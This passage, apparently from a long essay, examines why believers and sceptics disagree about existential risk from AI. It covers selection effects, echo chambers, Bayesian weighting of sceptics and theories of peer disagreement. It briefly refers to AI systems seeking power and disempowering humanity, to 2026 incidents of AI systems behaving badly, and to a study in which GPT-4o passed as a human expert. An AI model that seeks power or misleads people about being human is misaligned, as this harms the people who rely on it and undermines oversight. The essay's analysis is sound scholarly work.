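Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel suggested in 2019 that the case for AI risk had shifted from one argument to another. Carlsmith's list of how he differs from earlier writers illustrates the shift. He puts less weight on a very rapid jump in ability, on AI improving itself and on one system coming to dominate the world. He also avoids describing AI systems as maximisers of a mathematical function, and he tries to answer objections that arose after machine learning became the main way to build AI.

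He sees some drift but thinks the core has stayed fairly constant: advanced agents would be very powerful and, with the wrong objectives, might have reasons to disempower people. The record partly supports him. MIRI's 2014 agenda already relied on instrumental convergence, which is still central. Not everyone has abandoned the older version, either. Swoboda and colleagues included an intelligence explosion as a step when they set out the standard argument in 2025.

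Researchers are supposed to drop premises that fail, so changing an argument is not a fault in itself. But it is a warning sign if they remain equally confident in the conclusion after it has lost some of its support. Suppose a person puts the risk at 30 per cent, and 20 of those percentage points come from scenarios with a sudden explosion. If Thorstad convinces them that an explosion is only half as likely as they thought, and they have learned nothing else, their estimate should fall to about 20 per cent. They may later find good reasons to raise it again, but those reasons should be new, and they should be able to say how much each one adds.

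By this standard, Carlsmith's revision looks healthy. He removed the more dramatic assumptions, stated what remained so that others could attack it, and arrived at an estimate far below MIRI's. The community as a whole is harder to judge, because the people who make the newer arguments are often not the people who made the older ones. A change in what the community publishes may come from new members with different reasons, without anyone having kept a conclusion while replacing its support. Testing this would require following individuals and comparing their estimates before and after they gave up a premise.

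Sceptics need the same scrutiny. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn it off. By 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use. Other sceptics have kept their conclusion after advances in AI undermined their reasons for it. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees compared worrying about AI in 2022 to worrying after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, then admitted that "one could also argue that I'm moving the goalposts". A sceptic who used to say that AGI was centuries away and now says that people will easily control it may have good grounds for both claims. But if easy control had always been enough to make the risk negligible, the sceptic never needed the claim about timing. If it had not, the sceptic's estimate of the risk should have gone up when the claim about timing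 failed.

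## Looking for bias in sceptics and in believers

When people keep a conclusion after losing their reasons for it, something other than those reasons may explain why they believe it. Believers in AI risk suspect that sceptics are protecting their careers or can't face a frightening idea, while sceptics suspect that believers enjoy the thought of saving the world or make a living from the cause. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the AI field's long history of bold claims to vague core concepts, the worldviews of the people involved and the temptation to profit from the excitement.

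Anyone can invent a story like this about an opponent, so the stories need testing. We can test one by naming a cause that could produce the belief whether or not the belief is true, working out what else we would see if that cause were strong, and checking whether we see it. For example, if money explains why engineers doubt the danger, people with no money at stake should doubt it less. Believers most often explain the disagreement by lack of knowledge, which has already turned out to account for only part of it.

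### Money, dislike and absurdity

Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI researchers' careers can make the danger hard for them to accept. If this were the main cause of scepticism, people with no career in AI should be more worried than people who have one. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts. The comparison is imperfect, because some of those experts probably specialised in AI's dangers. Still, superforecasters don't lose their jobs if governments restrict AI, so career interest can't explain why their estimates of the risk were so low.

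Among people who work in AI, those in industry usually have more money at stake than academics. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but slightly less sceptical on some other questions. The industry averages seem to come from only 14 people, and gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

Other critics think financial interest works in the opposite direction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that powerful companies promote talk of AGI to raise their own value, and that stories about machines escaping control guarantee them attention. The same motive could therefore explain both an executive who dismisses the danger and one who warns about it, so it is of no use as an explanation until somebody commits to a prediction. If the warnings are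 advertising, companies should stop giving them once doing so costs money. OpenAI paused part of its training in 2026 and shelved a release, which counts a little against the advertising theory, though fear of lawsuits or new laws could also explain it.

Some people admit to disliking the messenger. A contributor to *Dispatches from the present*, in the magazine The Point, calls Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling of Harry Potter "frankly awful" and adds, "I am disinclined to trust bad novelists." The writer is also wary of people dazzled by wealth, and points out that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, was one of the most generous funders of research on AI risk. These may be reasons to give someone's word less weight, but they have no bearing on whether developers will learn to give AI systems good goals. If dislike matters much, the same text should persuade more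 people when it appears under another name.

The feeling that a conclusion is absurd is harder to isolate, because claims that sound absurd often are false. If this feeling biases people, they should give the conclusion a lower probability than their own answers about the premises imply. But the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's six premises gave a direct estimate higher than the product of their answers. That comparison is rough, and the feeling may already have influenced their answers about the premises. They most doubted that AI systems that had already done great damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone, which is where the story begins to sound like a film. A researcher could test for this bias by describing the same loss of control to one group in the language of an accident report and to another in the language of science fiction.

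### Arguments that nobody in the room can refute

A sceptic may also admit that they can't find the flaw in an argument and still decline to believe it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends this response in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, although it looks like stubbornness.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and that he should stop trying and believe the professors of archaeology.

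This is sound in terms of probability. How far a convincing argument should move someone depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is how often true claims come with convincing arguments divided by how often false ones do. Suppose a person gives a strange claim a 1 per cent chance of being true. If convincing arguments turn up for 90 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 1 and the person should stay at 1 per cent. If they turn up for 90 per cent of true claims but only 30 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 3 and the person should move to about 3 per cent.

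Alexander thinks most people are right to resist any belief that sounds weird, because politicians, crooked businessmen and romantic partners could otherwise talk them into anything. Even his cleverest friends resist some weird beliefs this way. For example, he has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and has never met anyone who lives as if it were true. He trusts his own reason on most subjects, and refuses to be persuaded only when an argument is of a notoriously deceptive kind and in a field he knows little about.

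Alexander concedes that if everyone followed this policy, nobody would discover that something basic and unquestioned was wrong. But a law student who commented on the essay had been researching the history of eugenics and found its supporters' arguments very convincing. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considers wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so he may have been lucky, or he may have distrusted a clever argument for a terrible conclusion.

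An AI sceptic who really follows this policy, rather than using it as an excuse, should be just as unmoved by clever arguments that AI will be safe, such as the claim that a very intelligent machine would discover morality for itself. They should also be willing to name some other kind of evidence that would move them. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study meet the second requirement, because they said in advance which behaviour in real systems would raise their estimates.

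The policy doesn't lead to a very low estimate as directly as a sceptic might hope. Alexander stopped judging the arguments about ancient history and deferred to the specialists. Someone who did the same with AI could defer to published AI researchers, whose median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10 per cent. A sceptic can object that archaeologists have excavated the evidence against Velikovsky, while AI researchers have never studied a superintelligence. That is a fair reason to defer less to AI researchers. But the sceptic then has to choose someone else to trust or use a starting estimate that also needs a defence, and the policy doesn't help with either.

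Giving up on judging the arguments is more reasonable for some listeners than for others. Someone with only an hour for the subject probably can't learn to tell good arguments from bad in that time. An official deciding whether to regulate AI companies has less excuse, because they can study the subject for months or hire people who will.

### Stubborn beliefs and tailored evidence

Some believers make the broader accusation that people don't change their minds about things they don't want to be true. Conspiracy theorists are supposed to be the extreme case, so experiments on them are a useful test of this.

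Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who had none described some other belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Each person rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after a short exchange with GPT-4o, which argued against that belief using facts and evidence. Among the 955 people analysed, confidence fell by about 10 points for the conspiracy believers and by 5 for the others.

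Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference. Of those told "expert", 45 per cent later described their partner in ways that showed they thought it was human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Having the model write in a more human style didn't matter either.

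The debunking conversation may not account for the whole 10-point fall. Everyone in the study had that conversation, so there was no control group that talked about something else. The researchers had also dropped anyone whose confidence started below 50, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, although the related experiments in *Just the Facts* did have a control group. Even the full 10 points is modest. Boissin and colleagues report it as a fall of about 12 per cent, which implies that the average conspiracy believer went from roughly 85 to 75 and still believed the theory.

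Even so, these people supposedly had every reason to ignore the evidence, and on average they gave it some weight. That makes it less plausible that AI sceptics kept their views because they were closed-minded. The difference is more likely to be in the material each group was given. The model could answer a claim about a past event with existing facts, chosen to address the version the participant had just written down. Sceptics of AI risk have mostly read general texts, and the evidence they want concerns machines that nobody has built yet. Gates's long one-to-one interviews come closest to a tailored conversation in the AI dispute, and about half of the researchers interviewed later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

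The result about labels is only weak evidence on whether people reject arguments because they dislike the messenger, since neither "AI" nor "expert" is a name that participants already despised. A closer test would attribute the same argument to Yudkowsky, to an unknown engineer and to a researcher the participants admire. A fair version would also include believers, with a model arguing against the reason each of them considers strongest for their belief.

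### A thousand sincere people

Suppose that 100,000 people come across an argument with a subtle flaw, and 1 per cent of them accept it. These 1,000 believers may be clever and honest, and each may have reached the conclusion alone. They find one another, start a forum, and discover that nearly everyone there who has thought hard about the matter agrees. The other 99,000 move on, and very few of them write down why they weren't convinced.

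If half of 2,000 listeners accepted a sound argument, they would form a community of the same size, and its members would be just as sincere. Members can't tell which of the two communities they belong to by asking each other. They need to know how many people like themselves heard the argument and rejected it, and they should ask people who heard it without seeking it out.

For AI, the answer seems to depend on the conclusion being argued for. Gates recruited most interviewees regardless of whether they cared about AI risk, and the interviewees were split on both arguments, so the acceptance rate was far above 1 in 100. But about three-quarters of researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk at 25 per cent or less, so the view that catastrophe is nearly certain must have a much lower acceptance rate. Neither rate shows whether the arguments are sound, since flawed arguments can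 be popular. Still, agreement among people at MIRI that the chance of extinction is above 90 per cent is much closer to the 1-in-100 case than agreement among researchers that the danger is worth studying.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, makes the same point using the example of a diet. Someone who believes in the Paleo diet gathers a group of people they trust because those people believe in it too. The group's unanimous support for the diet should add much less to that person's confidence than agreement from people chosen on some other basis, because the method of choosing them guaranteed it. This holds even if all of them reached their belief independently. Nguyen argues that their agreement on anything else that follows from the shared belief should also count for less. An organisation that hires people for their concern about AI should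 therefore learn little from its staff's concern, though it may still learn a good deal when they agree about something the hiring didn't select for, such as whether a training method works.

He also warns against counting copies as extra evidence. A follower who repeats whatever a guru says adds nothing to the guru's own testimony, just as a second copy of a newspaper adds nothing to the first. But people who rely on others aren't always mere copies. Most scientists accept climate change without having analysed the data, and their agreement still carries weight because they have good reasons for trusting the specialists. So when a forum member believes in AI risk because Yudkowsky or Bostrom does, how much that belief counts as evidence depends on how the member decided whom to trust.

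### Losing people one step at a time

In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, posted on LessWrong by Noosphere89 (2025), the economist Philip Trammell describes how selection can work within a long argument. People hear a first round of reasons, and those who find them weak leave. Those who stay raise objections and hear replies, and again some leave. After several rounds, most of the people who know the deepest arguments believe the conclusion, because most of those who doubted it had already left.

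Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each listener has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each one. Of 1,000 listeners, about 134 reach the last step and 107 accept it. A survey of only those who reached the last step will find that 80 per cent are believers, although 89 per cent of the original listeners were not persuaded. Each sceptic also looks foolish, because 80 per cent of people accept the step that sceptic rejected. Believers can therefore truthfully report that most people would disagree with any particular sceptic's objection, even though most people reject the argument.

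In one of the thoughtful replies on LessWrong, a member called Raemon says he held back for years from fully accepting that AI risk was a big deal, because clever arguers might have convinced him of something false. This was Alexander's policy in practice. Raemon changed his mind over about four years, partly because he read the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and thought they hadn't understood or addressed the main points.

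Bad criticism from able people is some evidence that good criticism is hard to find. But Trammell's process would produce the same impression if the argument were flawed, because anyone who has accepted all ten steps will think every critic has got an easy step wrong. Noosphere89 replies that bad criticism counts in an argument's favour, but that the selection effect is so hard to remove that arguments can supply only limited evidence. Raemon could separate the two explanations by asking people who have accepted neither side to judge an exchange between a critic and a believer. Raemon adds that he has more recently met critics who address most of the real points, though they haven't persuaded him that the risk is small.

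Noosphere89 also quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who compares some belief systems to email fraud. An absurd opening story drives wary people away at once, so the fraudster spends time only on the gullible. A group with one off-putting belief, or a rude leader, may hear few objections to its other beliefs because the people who could have objected left early. 1a3orn thinks this can happen without anyone intending it. For instance, a reader put off by Yudkowsky's fiction may never reach his premises.

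This doesn't seem to have happened to the alignment community as a whole. If it had, the community's more careful arguments should have attracted few careful critics. But Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to criticise Carlsmith's report, and he published their reviews, including one that put the risk at 0.00002 per cent.

A small group can also be right when nearly everyone else is wrong, and Noosphere89 thinks this makes selection especially hard to detect. In theoretical physics, a few people understand much more than their colleagues. But the post quotes a speaker who expects ability to matter less in machine learning, where experiments and engineering have been very influential. That weakens any suggestion that only a few exceptional people can follow the argument about AI.

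### Approval, funding and a sense of mission

Selection alone could produce a community of sincere people who agree. Other causes might keep them agreeing.

One possible source of bias is the desire for friends' approval. If it has much influence, people should express more moderate views when nobody can identify them, and those who disagree openly should be penalised. *casebash's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a small example. Matthew Barnett argued there that speeding up AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harms big enough to outweigh them. Readers gave his comment a negative score, and another member then asked people not to vote it into the negative. One comment can't show whether the forum's members are more inclined to penalise dissent or to protect it. The forum could find out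 by hiding names for a month and comparing the scores of equally careful comments on each side.

Funding might also bias researchers more crudely, by leading them to raise their estimates to please whoever pays them. There is little evidence of this. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith when he published an estimate far below MIRI's, and it paid for the 2023 study in which the sceptics hardly changed their views.

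But money can shift the average opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. A researcher who decides that the risk is negligible has little reason to keep studying it and will struggle to get a grant to do so. Suppose a community has 50 members who put the risk at 10 per cent and 50 who put it at 40, for an average of 25. If 30 of the less worried members leave for other work, the average among the remaining 70 rises to 31 per cent without any new evidence. To measure this effect, someone could survey everyone who took part in a training programme for safety researchers five years ago and compare the estimates of those who stayed in the field with the estimates of those who left.

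The sceptics' side also loses members who change their minds. When Geoffrey Hinton became worried about AI, people began counting him as a believer instead of a sceptic. The remaining sceptics will always look impossible to persuade, because anyone who was persuaded has left the group. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited sceptics for its 2023 study in a way that had the same effect.

Believers perhaps most resent the accusation that a sense of mission biases them. Someone who has organised their life around preventing a catastrophe might be reluctant to hear that it isn't coming. If so, we would expect believers to raise their estimates of the risk more readily than they lower them. But in the 2023 study, every concerned participant who changed their estimate lowered it. Half of them gave political reasons, which might be easier for a campaigner to accept than being wrong about AI.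 Even so, they were willing to accept good news, which we wouldn't expect if the strong form of the accusation were true.

### Not hearing and not trusting

Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that he thinks people confuse when they call any group whose members agree an "echo chamber". In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other voices because their network leaves those voices out, often by accident. Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. By his definition, they must trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. The group maintains this gap by discrediting outsiders and boosting insiders, and accepting the beliefs that justify the gap is a condition of membership.

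Bubbles and echo chambers also need different cures. Giving people the missing information bursts a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen the group's beliefs, because members have been told to expect it. Nguyen's *Escape the echo chamber* gives the example of a radio host who warns listeners that his critics serve a corrupt elite, so that every new criticism looks like a sign that he was right.

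Both sides of the AI dispute have bubbles. Most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment, although they worked in the field it concerns. On the believers' side, Bareis and colleagues found that the academic papers they reviewed widely disregarded counterarguments, the lessons of history and the findings of other disciplines, with a few exceptions such as Thorstad's paper. This is a qualitative judgement by three critics of the field. They also looked only at peer-reviewed work, although they noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so they left out many of the places where believers and sceptics answer each other. The 2022 tournament provides better evidence, because the strongest believers overestimated how worried the other participants were, which is a mistake people in a bubble make.

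In 2023, both groups heard each other out for two months and hardly moved, so ignorance of the other side can't explain why they still disagreed. They may have distrusted each other. As a basic check for an echo chamber, Nguyen suggests asking whether a community's beliefs actively undermine the trustworthiness of any outsider who rejects its central dogmas. This check needs care, because healthy communities often dismiss outsiders too. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018) gives the example of medical researchers, who would never finish any work if they listened to every amateur with a theory of disease. Such a community can be healthy as long as it dismisses people based on how reliable they are and lets outsiders earn a hearing by showing that they know the subject.

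One way to test either camp for bias is to ask what an outsider would have to do to be taken seriously. A believer might ask critics to read Carlsmith and say which premise they reject, and an outsider can do that and remain a sceptic. Raemon passes this test, since he credits some critics with engaging properly while still disagreeing with them. A believer who takes continued disagreement as proof that the critic hasn't understood would fail it.

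Some sceptics come close to failing it too. Bareis and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace concern about AI extinction to a bundle of seven ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism. The history may be accurate and worth knowing, but a reader who concludes from it that anyone worried about AI either belongs to the bundle or has something to sell has a reason to dismiss every future warning unread, including Bengio's or one from an engineer who has never heard of effective altruism.

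These examples show some people's habits, but they don't show that either camp as a whole is an echo chamber. A researcher could test for that directly by borrowing the labels from the conspiracy experiment. They could write one accurate report of an AI system's behaviour, then tell half the participants that it came from a safety organisation and the other half that it came from a university group known for its scepticism. If both camps change their estimates by the same amount whatever the label, trust isn't the obstacle, but it is if either camp changes its estimates only when the report is attributed to its own side.

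The order in which people hear the arguments may also affect what they believe. Nguyen describes a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber and later judges the outside world by the echo chamber's standards. A teenager raised elsewhere who heard the same claims in the opposite order would probably see through them. Many believers first heard about AI risk from people who already accepted it, and many engineers first heard about it as a joke. A study could randomly assign newcomers to read either the believers' or the sceptics' case first, then compare their final estimates of the risk.

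### Stating the other side's case

None of these causes shows that anyone is wrong. A roofer who says your roof is about to leak wants to sell you a new one, which is a good reason not to take his word for it but isn't evidence that the roof is sound. If you can climb a ladder and see the cracked tiles, his motive no longer matters.

In the debate about AI, people's motives matter when we rely on their opinions because we can't check the claims ourselves, as members of the public often can't. Motives matter much less when someone has given an argument whose steps we can examine. Both sides have motives. A sceptic who attributes belief in AI risk to funding and a believer who attributes doubt to career interests each give us a reason to trust the other's opinion less, but neither explanation changes how likely AI systems are to seek power.

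Before explaining why opponents believe something, it helps to check that they do believe it. Either side can do this by writing out the other's case and asking people who hold that view whether they would sign it as their own.

Critics can easily describe a view in terms its holders would reject. Bareis and colleagues describe longtermism as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than the lives of those now on Earth. Many longtermists would reject that description because it suggests that a future person counts for more than a present one. They hold that each counts the same and that there may be vastly more people in the future. The review also found many papers that link losing control of AI to machines becoming conscious. A critic who presented that as the alignment argument would misstate it, since the central argument doesn't depend on machines being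 conscious.

A believer who writes that sceptics think powerful AI is impossible would also fail, because the sceptics in the 2023 study expected it by 2100 about as confidently as the concerned participants did. A believer would do better to write that AI will probably become very capable, but that many things would have to go wrong before it could kill or permanently disempower nearly everyone, and people would have chances to stop it along the way.

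The participants in that study largely passed this test, although some still felt misunderstood. They may have had motives of their own, but they were at least disagreeing with views their opponents held.

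## How far a failure to persuade should change a believer's mind

Suppose a believer has listened to the sceptics, can state their case in terms they would accept, and finds no bias that explains their doubts. Suppose too that the sceptics have done the same for the believer and still give the danger a low probability. Their continued doubt is then itself evidence, and the believer has to decide how much weight to give it.

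### What one sceptic's resistance is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a believer puts the chance that advanced AI is a grave danger at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, and then learns that an informed sceptic remains unconvinced. Suppose also that such sceptics would remain unconvinced 90 per cent of the time if AI were not a grave danger and 60 per cent of the time if it were. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds, so the odds become 2 to 3 and the believer's estimate falls to 40 per cent. If the second figure were 20 per cent instead of 60, the ratio would be two-ninths and the estimate would fall to 18 per cent.

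The chance that informed sceptics would stay unconvinced even if the conclusion were true can be called the resistance rate. This table shows where believers end up, in per cent, if sceptics would reject a false conclusion 90 per cent of the time:

| Confidence before | Resistance rate 90% | Resistance rate 60% | Resistance rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 18 |
| 90 | 90 | 86 | 67 |

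The 90 per cent figure, for how often capable sceptics reject a false conclusion, matters much less. Most people would agree that they usually do, and changing the figure to 80 or 100 per cent only moves the believer's confidence from 40 per cent to 43 or 38. So when two people disagree about how much the sceptics' resistance proves, they nearly always disagree about how often such sceptics reject a true conclusion.

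Believers can check their estimate of the resistance rate by asking how much a sceptic's conversion would have raised their confidence. If the rate is 60 per cent, the argument would persuade 40 per cent of sceptics if its conclusion were true, compared with 10 per cent if it were false. A conversion would then multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by four, taking a believer from 50 to 80 per cent. Believers who would have treated a conversion as proof that the argument works can't dismiss a failure to persuade as meaningless.

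A believer applying the calculation to P(doom) would do better to ask whether the risk is high or low than whether a catastrophe will happen. A catastrophe may depend on elections, accidents and discoveries that nobody can foresee, and those can't affect how a sceptic responds to an argument today. Suppose a believer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 1 per cent, which gives an overall estimate of 20.5 per cent. If the sceptics' resistance lowers the chance of the high figure from 50 to 40 per cent, the overall estimate falls to 16.6 per cent. If it lowers that chance to 18 per cent, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent.

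Several of the explanations for scepticism raise the resistance rate. People who have seen only a one-sentence summary would stay unconvinced by nearly any argument, sound or not. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study said that theory did not move them and that they wanted demonstrations, so they would probably have stayed sceptical even if the danger was real but had not yet been demonstrated. A low starting estimate has the same effect, because someone who goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent has raised their estimate tenfold and still counts as a sceptic.

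Other findings lower the rate at which a good argument should be expected to fail. The same sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case, which removes the most obvious reason a good argument might not persuade them. Evidence that they were not closed-minded lowers the rate too. The incidents of 2026 should lower it further, since sceptics who wanted evidence of AI systems behaving badly now have some, though they had said in advance that such incidents would change their minds only a little.

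### Ten sceptics who share one reason

A likelihood ratio of two-thirds from one unconvinced sceptic is weak evidence. If ten sceptics independently stayed unconvinced, the believer would multiply the odds by two-thirds ten times, or by about 0.017 in total, and a confidence of 50 per cent would fall to under 2 per cent.

That answer is right only if the sceptics' reactions are independent of one another once we know whether the conclusion is true. Suppose instead that all ten distrust any forecast without precedent and would reject the argument for that reason. After hearing the first, we could have predicted the other nine, so the ten count as little more than one and the believer stays near 40 per cent. If the ten had three separate reasons between them, they would count as roughly three, and the believer would fall to about 23 per cent.

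Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the number of people who hold a view is weak evidence for it unless they reached it independently. He borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. The students are unlikely to have each reached their view alone. Like the followers of Nguyen's guru, students who adopt a teacher's view add no evidence beyond the teacher's own testimony.

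Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the observation that if two people are certain to respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is only one piece of evidence, even if they have never met. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, so several hundred of them applying that method to AI may tell us little more than a few dozen would. The point applies just as much to believers who learned the argument from the same few essays.

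Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a group's collective judgement becomes more accurate as the group grows, if its members are each right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated. Nobody has shown that errors are uncorrelated within either camp.

A fair count also includes the people the argument persuaded. On the figures above, one convert multiplies the odds by four and three sceptics together multiply them by 8/27, so a believer who starts at 50 per cent and hears from all four independently should end at 54 per cent. The AI researchers whom Gates interviewed were split on the arguments, and taken at face value, that split would favour the conclusion. But this assumes that only 10 per cent of listeners would accept a false conclusion, and a good speaker can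 probably persuade more. If 30 per cent accepted a false conclusion and 40 per cent a true one, a convert would multiply the odds by only 1.33, and the same four people would lower the believer's confidence to about 46 per cent.

Sceptics also differ in their reasons, which makes their doubt harder to weigh. David Wallace's low estimate in his review of Carlsmith came mainly from doubting that powerful AI was near. But he put the probability of the premise that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity at 75 per cent, nearly twice Carlsmith's figure. A believer who counts Wallace's low overall estimate against the argument should also count his 75 per cent in favour of that premise.

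### Giving a peer equal weight

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people know each other to be equally good judges, or "epistemic peers". Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equal in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty, and equally exposed to the evidence and arguments. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) instead counts someone as your peer if, setting aside your reasoning about the question, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

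The tests can give different results for AI. A sceptic who has read everything may be a believer's peer by Kelly's definition but not by Elga's, because the believer may think that even clever, well-read people tend to misjudge unprecedented technologies.

Elga defends the equal-weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. In his example, you and a friend watch a close horse race. You think horse A won, and your friend thinks horse B did. If you had no reason beforehand to think yourself the better judge, you should now think you are both equally likely to be right.

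His main argument is that otherwise you could conclude that you were the better judge merely because your friend kept disagreeing with you. Suppose you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed. After 20 independent disagreements, you would be about 95 per cent confident of having been right in more than half of them, and would conclude that you were the better judge, without having learned who won any of the races. A believer does the same thing by debating one sceptic after another, assuming each time that the sceptic has probably made a mistake, and concluding that sceptics are poor reasoners.

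Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar view with the example of a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, and your friend, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. You should now be much less sure of $43, and roughly as inclined to believe $45. Christensen's rule is that you should explain the disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, which rules out "It's $43, so she must have made the mistake." By the same rule, a believer may not argue that the danger is obviously large and the sceptics must therefore have misjudged it.

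If your friend had said $450 each, more than the whole bill, you could keep your own answer. Christensen thinks this is because you have checked your answer against the total, a much more reliable method than mental arithmetic, and have reason to doubt that your friend did the same. Some believers dismiss an estimate of 0.1 per cent as they would the $450 answer, and some sceptics dismiss 90 per cent in the same way, but neither group has a comparable way to check the estimate.

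Even two people who accept equal weight have to agree on how to apply it. At the end of FRI's 2023 study, the concerned median was 20 per cent and the sceptical median 0.12 per cent. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent. If they average in odds, by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, they get 1.7 per cent. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks there is an even chance that each side has the right figure, and it barely changes if the sceptics' figure drops from 0.12 per cent to a thousandth of that. The average in odds changes a lot, so a single wildly overconfident sceptic can pull it down. Elga does not think his view requires simple averaging in general, but anyone who applies it to AI has to choose a method, and here the choice changes the answer by a factor of six.

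### Peers are rarer than they look

The equal-weight view seems to require people to give up nearly every controversial opinion they hold. Elga answers that in messy disputes people seldom count their opponents as peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, and so expects her to be wrong about abortion too.

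Elga thinks that if Ann set aside her views on all those questions at once, too little of her outlook would be left for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgement. The equal-weight view would then not determine how much Ann should change her mind.

The two groups in FRI's study resemble Ann and Beth in some ways. They disagreed about how fast the world changes, whether the extinction of the mammoth is a useful precedent, and how far to trust an argument with many steps. A believer can therefore decline to treat the sceptics as peers without being inconsistent, and a sceptic can do the same to believers. This defence is rather uncomfortable because it lets people keep their views by pointing to how many other things they disagree about. Elga denies that it allows anyone to stop listening, and adds that his view still requires people to defer to others far more than most do.

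Elga's standard also implies that believers should be most troubled by disagreement from people who share their outlook. Carlsmith accepts instrumental convergence, takes long arguments seriously and worked for a foundation that funds research on AI risk, yet he published an estimate far below MIRI's. MIRI can't explain away his doubts as a difference in method as easily as it could a superforecaster's.

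### The original evidence still counts

Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose you and I study the same evidence, which makes a claim unlikely. You correctly give the claim a probability of 20 per cent, and I misread the evidence and give it 80. On the equal-weight view, we should both move to 50. Kelly agrees that I should lower my estimate, but he finds it implausible that you should raise yours by as much, since only you read the evidence correctly.

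He finds it still less plausible that two mistakes can justify each other. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30 per cent confidence in a claim, but one person is 70 per cent confident and another is 90 per cent confident. They compare estimates and both move to 80. The equal-weight view implies that 80 per cent is now reasonable for them, although each has learned only the other's overconfident estimate. The same could happen in any forum where people compare estimates of AI risk, whether those estimates are too high or too low.

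Kelly's alternative is the total-evidence view, which counts both the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently. Their relative weight depends on how much there is of each. He describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof, recognises it as sound, and shows it separately to many colleagues, who all reject it. Although their verdicts are misleading, Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident, because people who only think they have proved something can feel as certain as people who have.

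That example counts against the alignment argument more than it first seems to. A proof is about as strong as evidence can be, and even the mathematician who wrote it should become somewhat less confident when nobody accepts it. The central argument about AI is more open to doubt because several of its premises are matters of judgement, though unlike the proof it has many capable supporters.

With enough independent peers, the two views nearly coincide. Elga accepts that 99 independent peers should outweigh your own opinion, as they would if they all disagreed with your answer to the sum, and Kelly accepts that enough peer opinion can outweigh the original evidence. They differ most when there are only a few well-informed critics, which is roughly the alignment community's situation. Kelly's view seems better in that case, because a believer who has read Carlsmith's reviewers has their reasons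 as well as their numbers. If the reasons are bad, the numbers should count for less, but they should still count for something, because the believer can't be sure of having judged the reasons well.

### Aumann's theorem and different starting points

Bostrom and colleagues summarise a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 about when rational people must agree. If people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, start from the same prior probabilities, and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates, their estimates must be the same. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The people don't need to have seen the same evidence, because each person's estimate carries information about what that person has seen.

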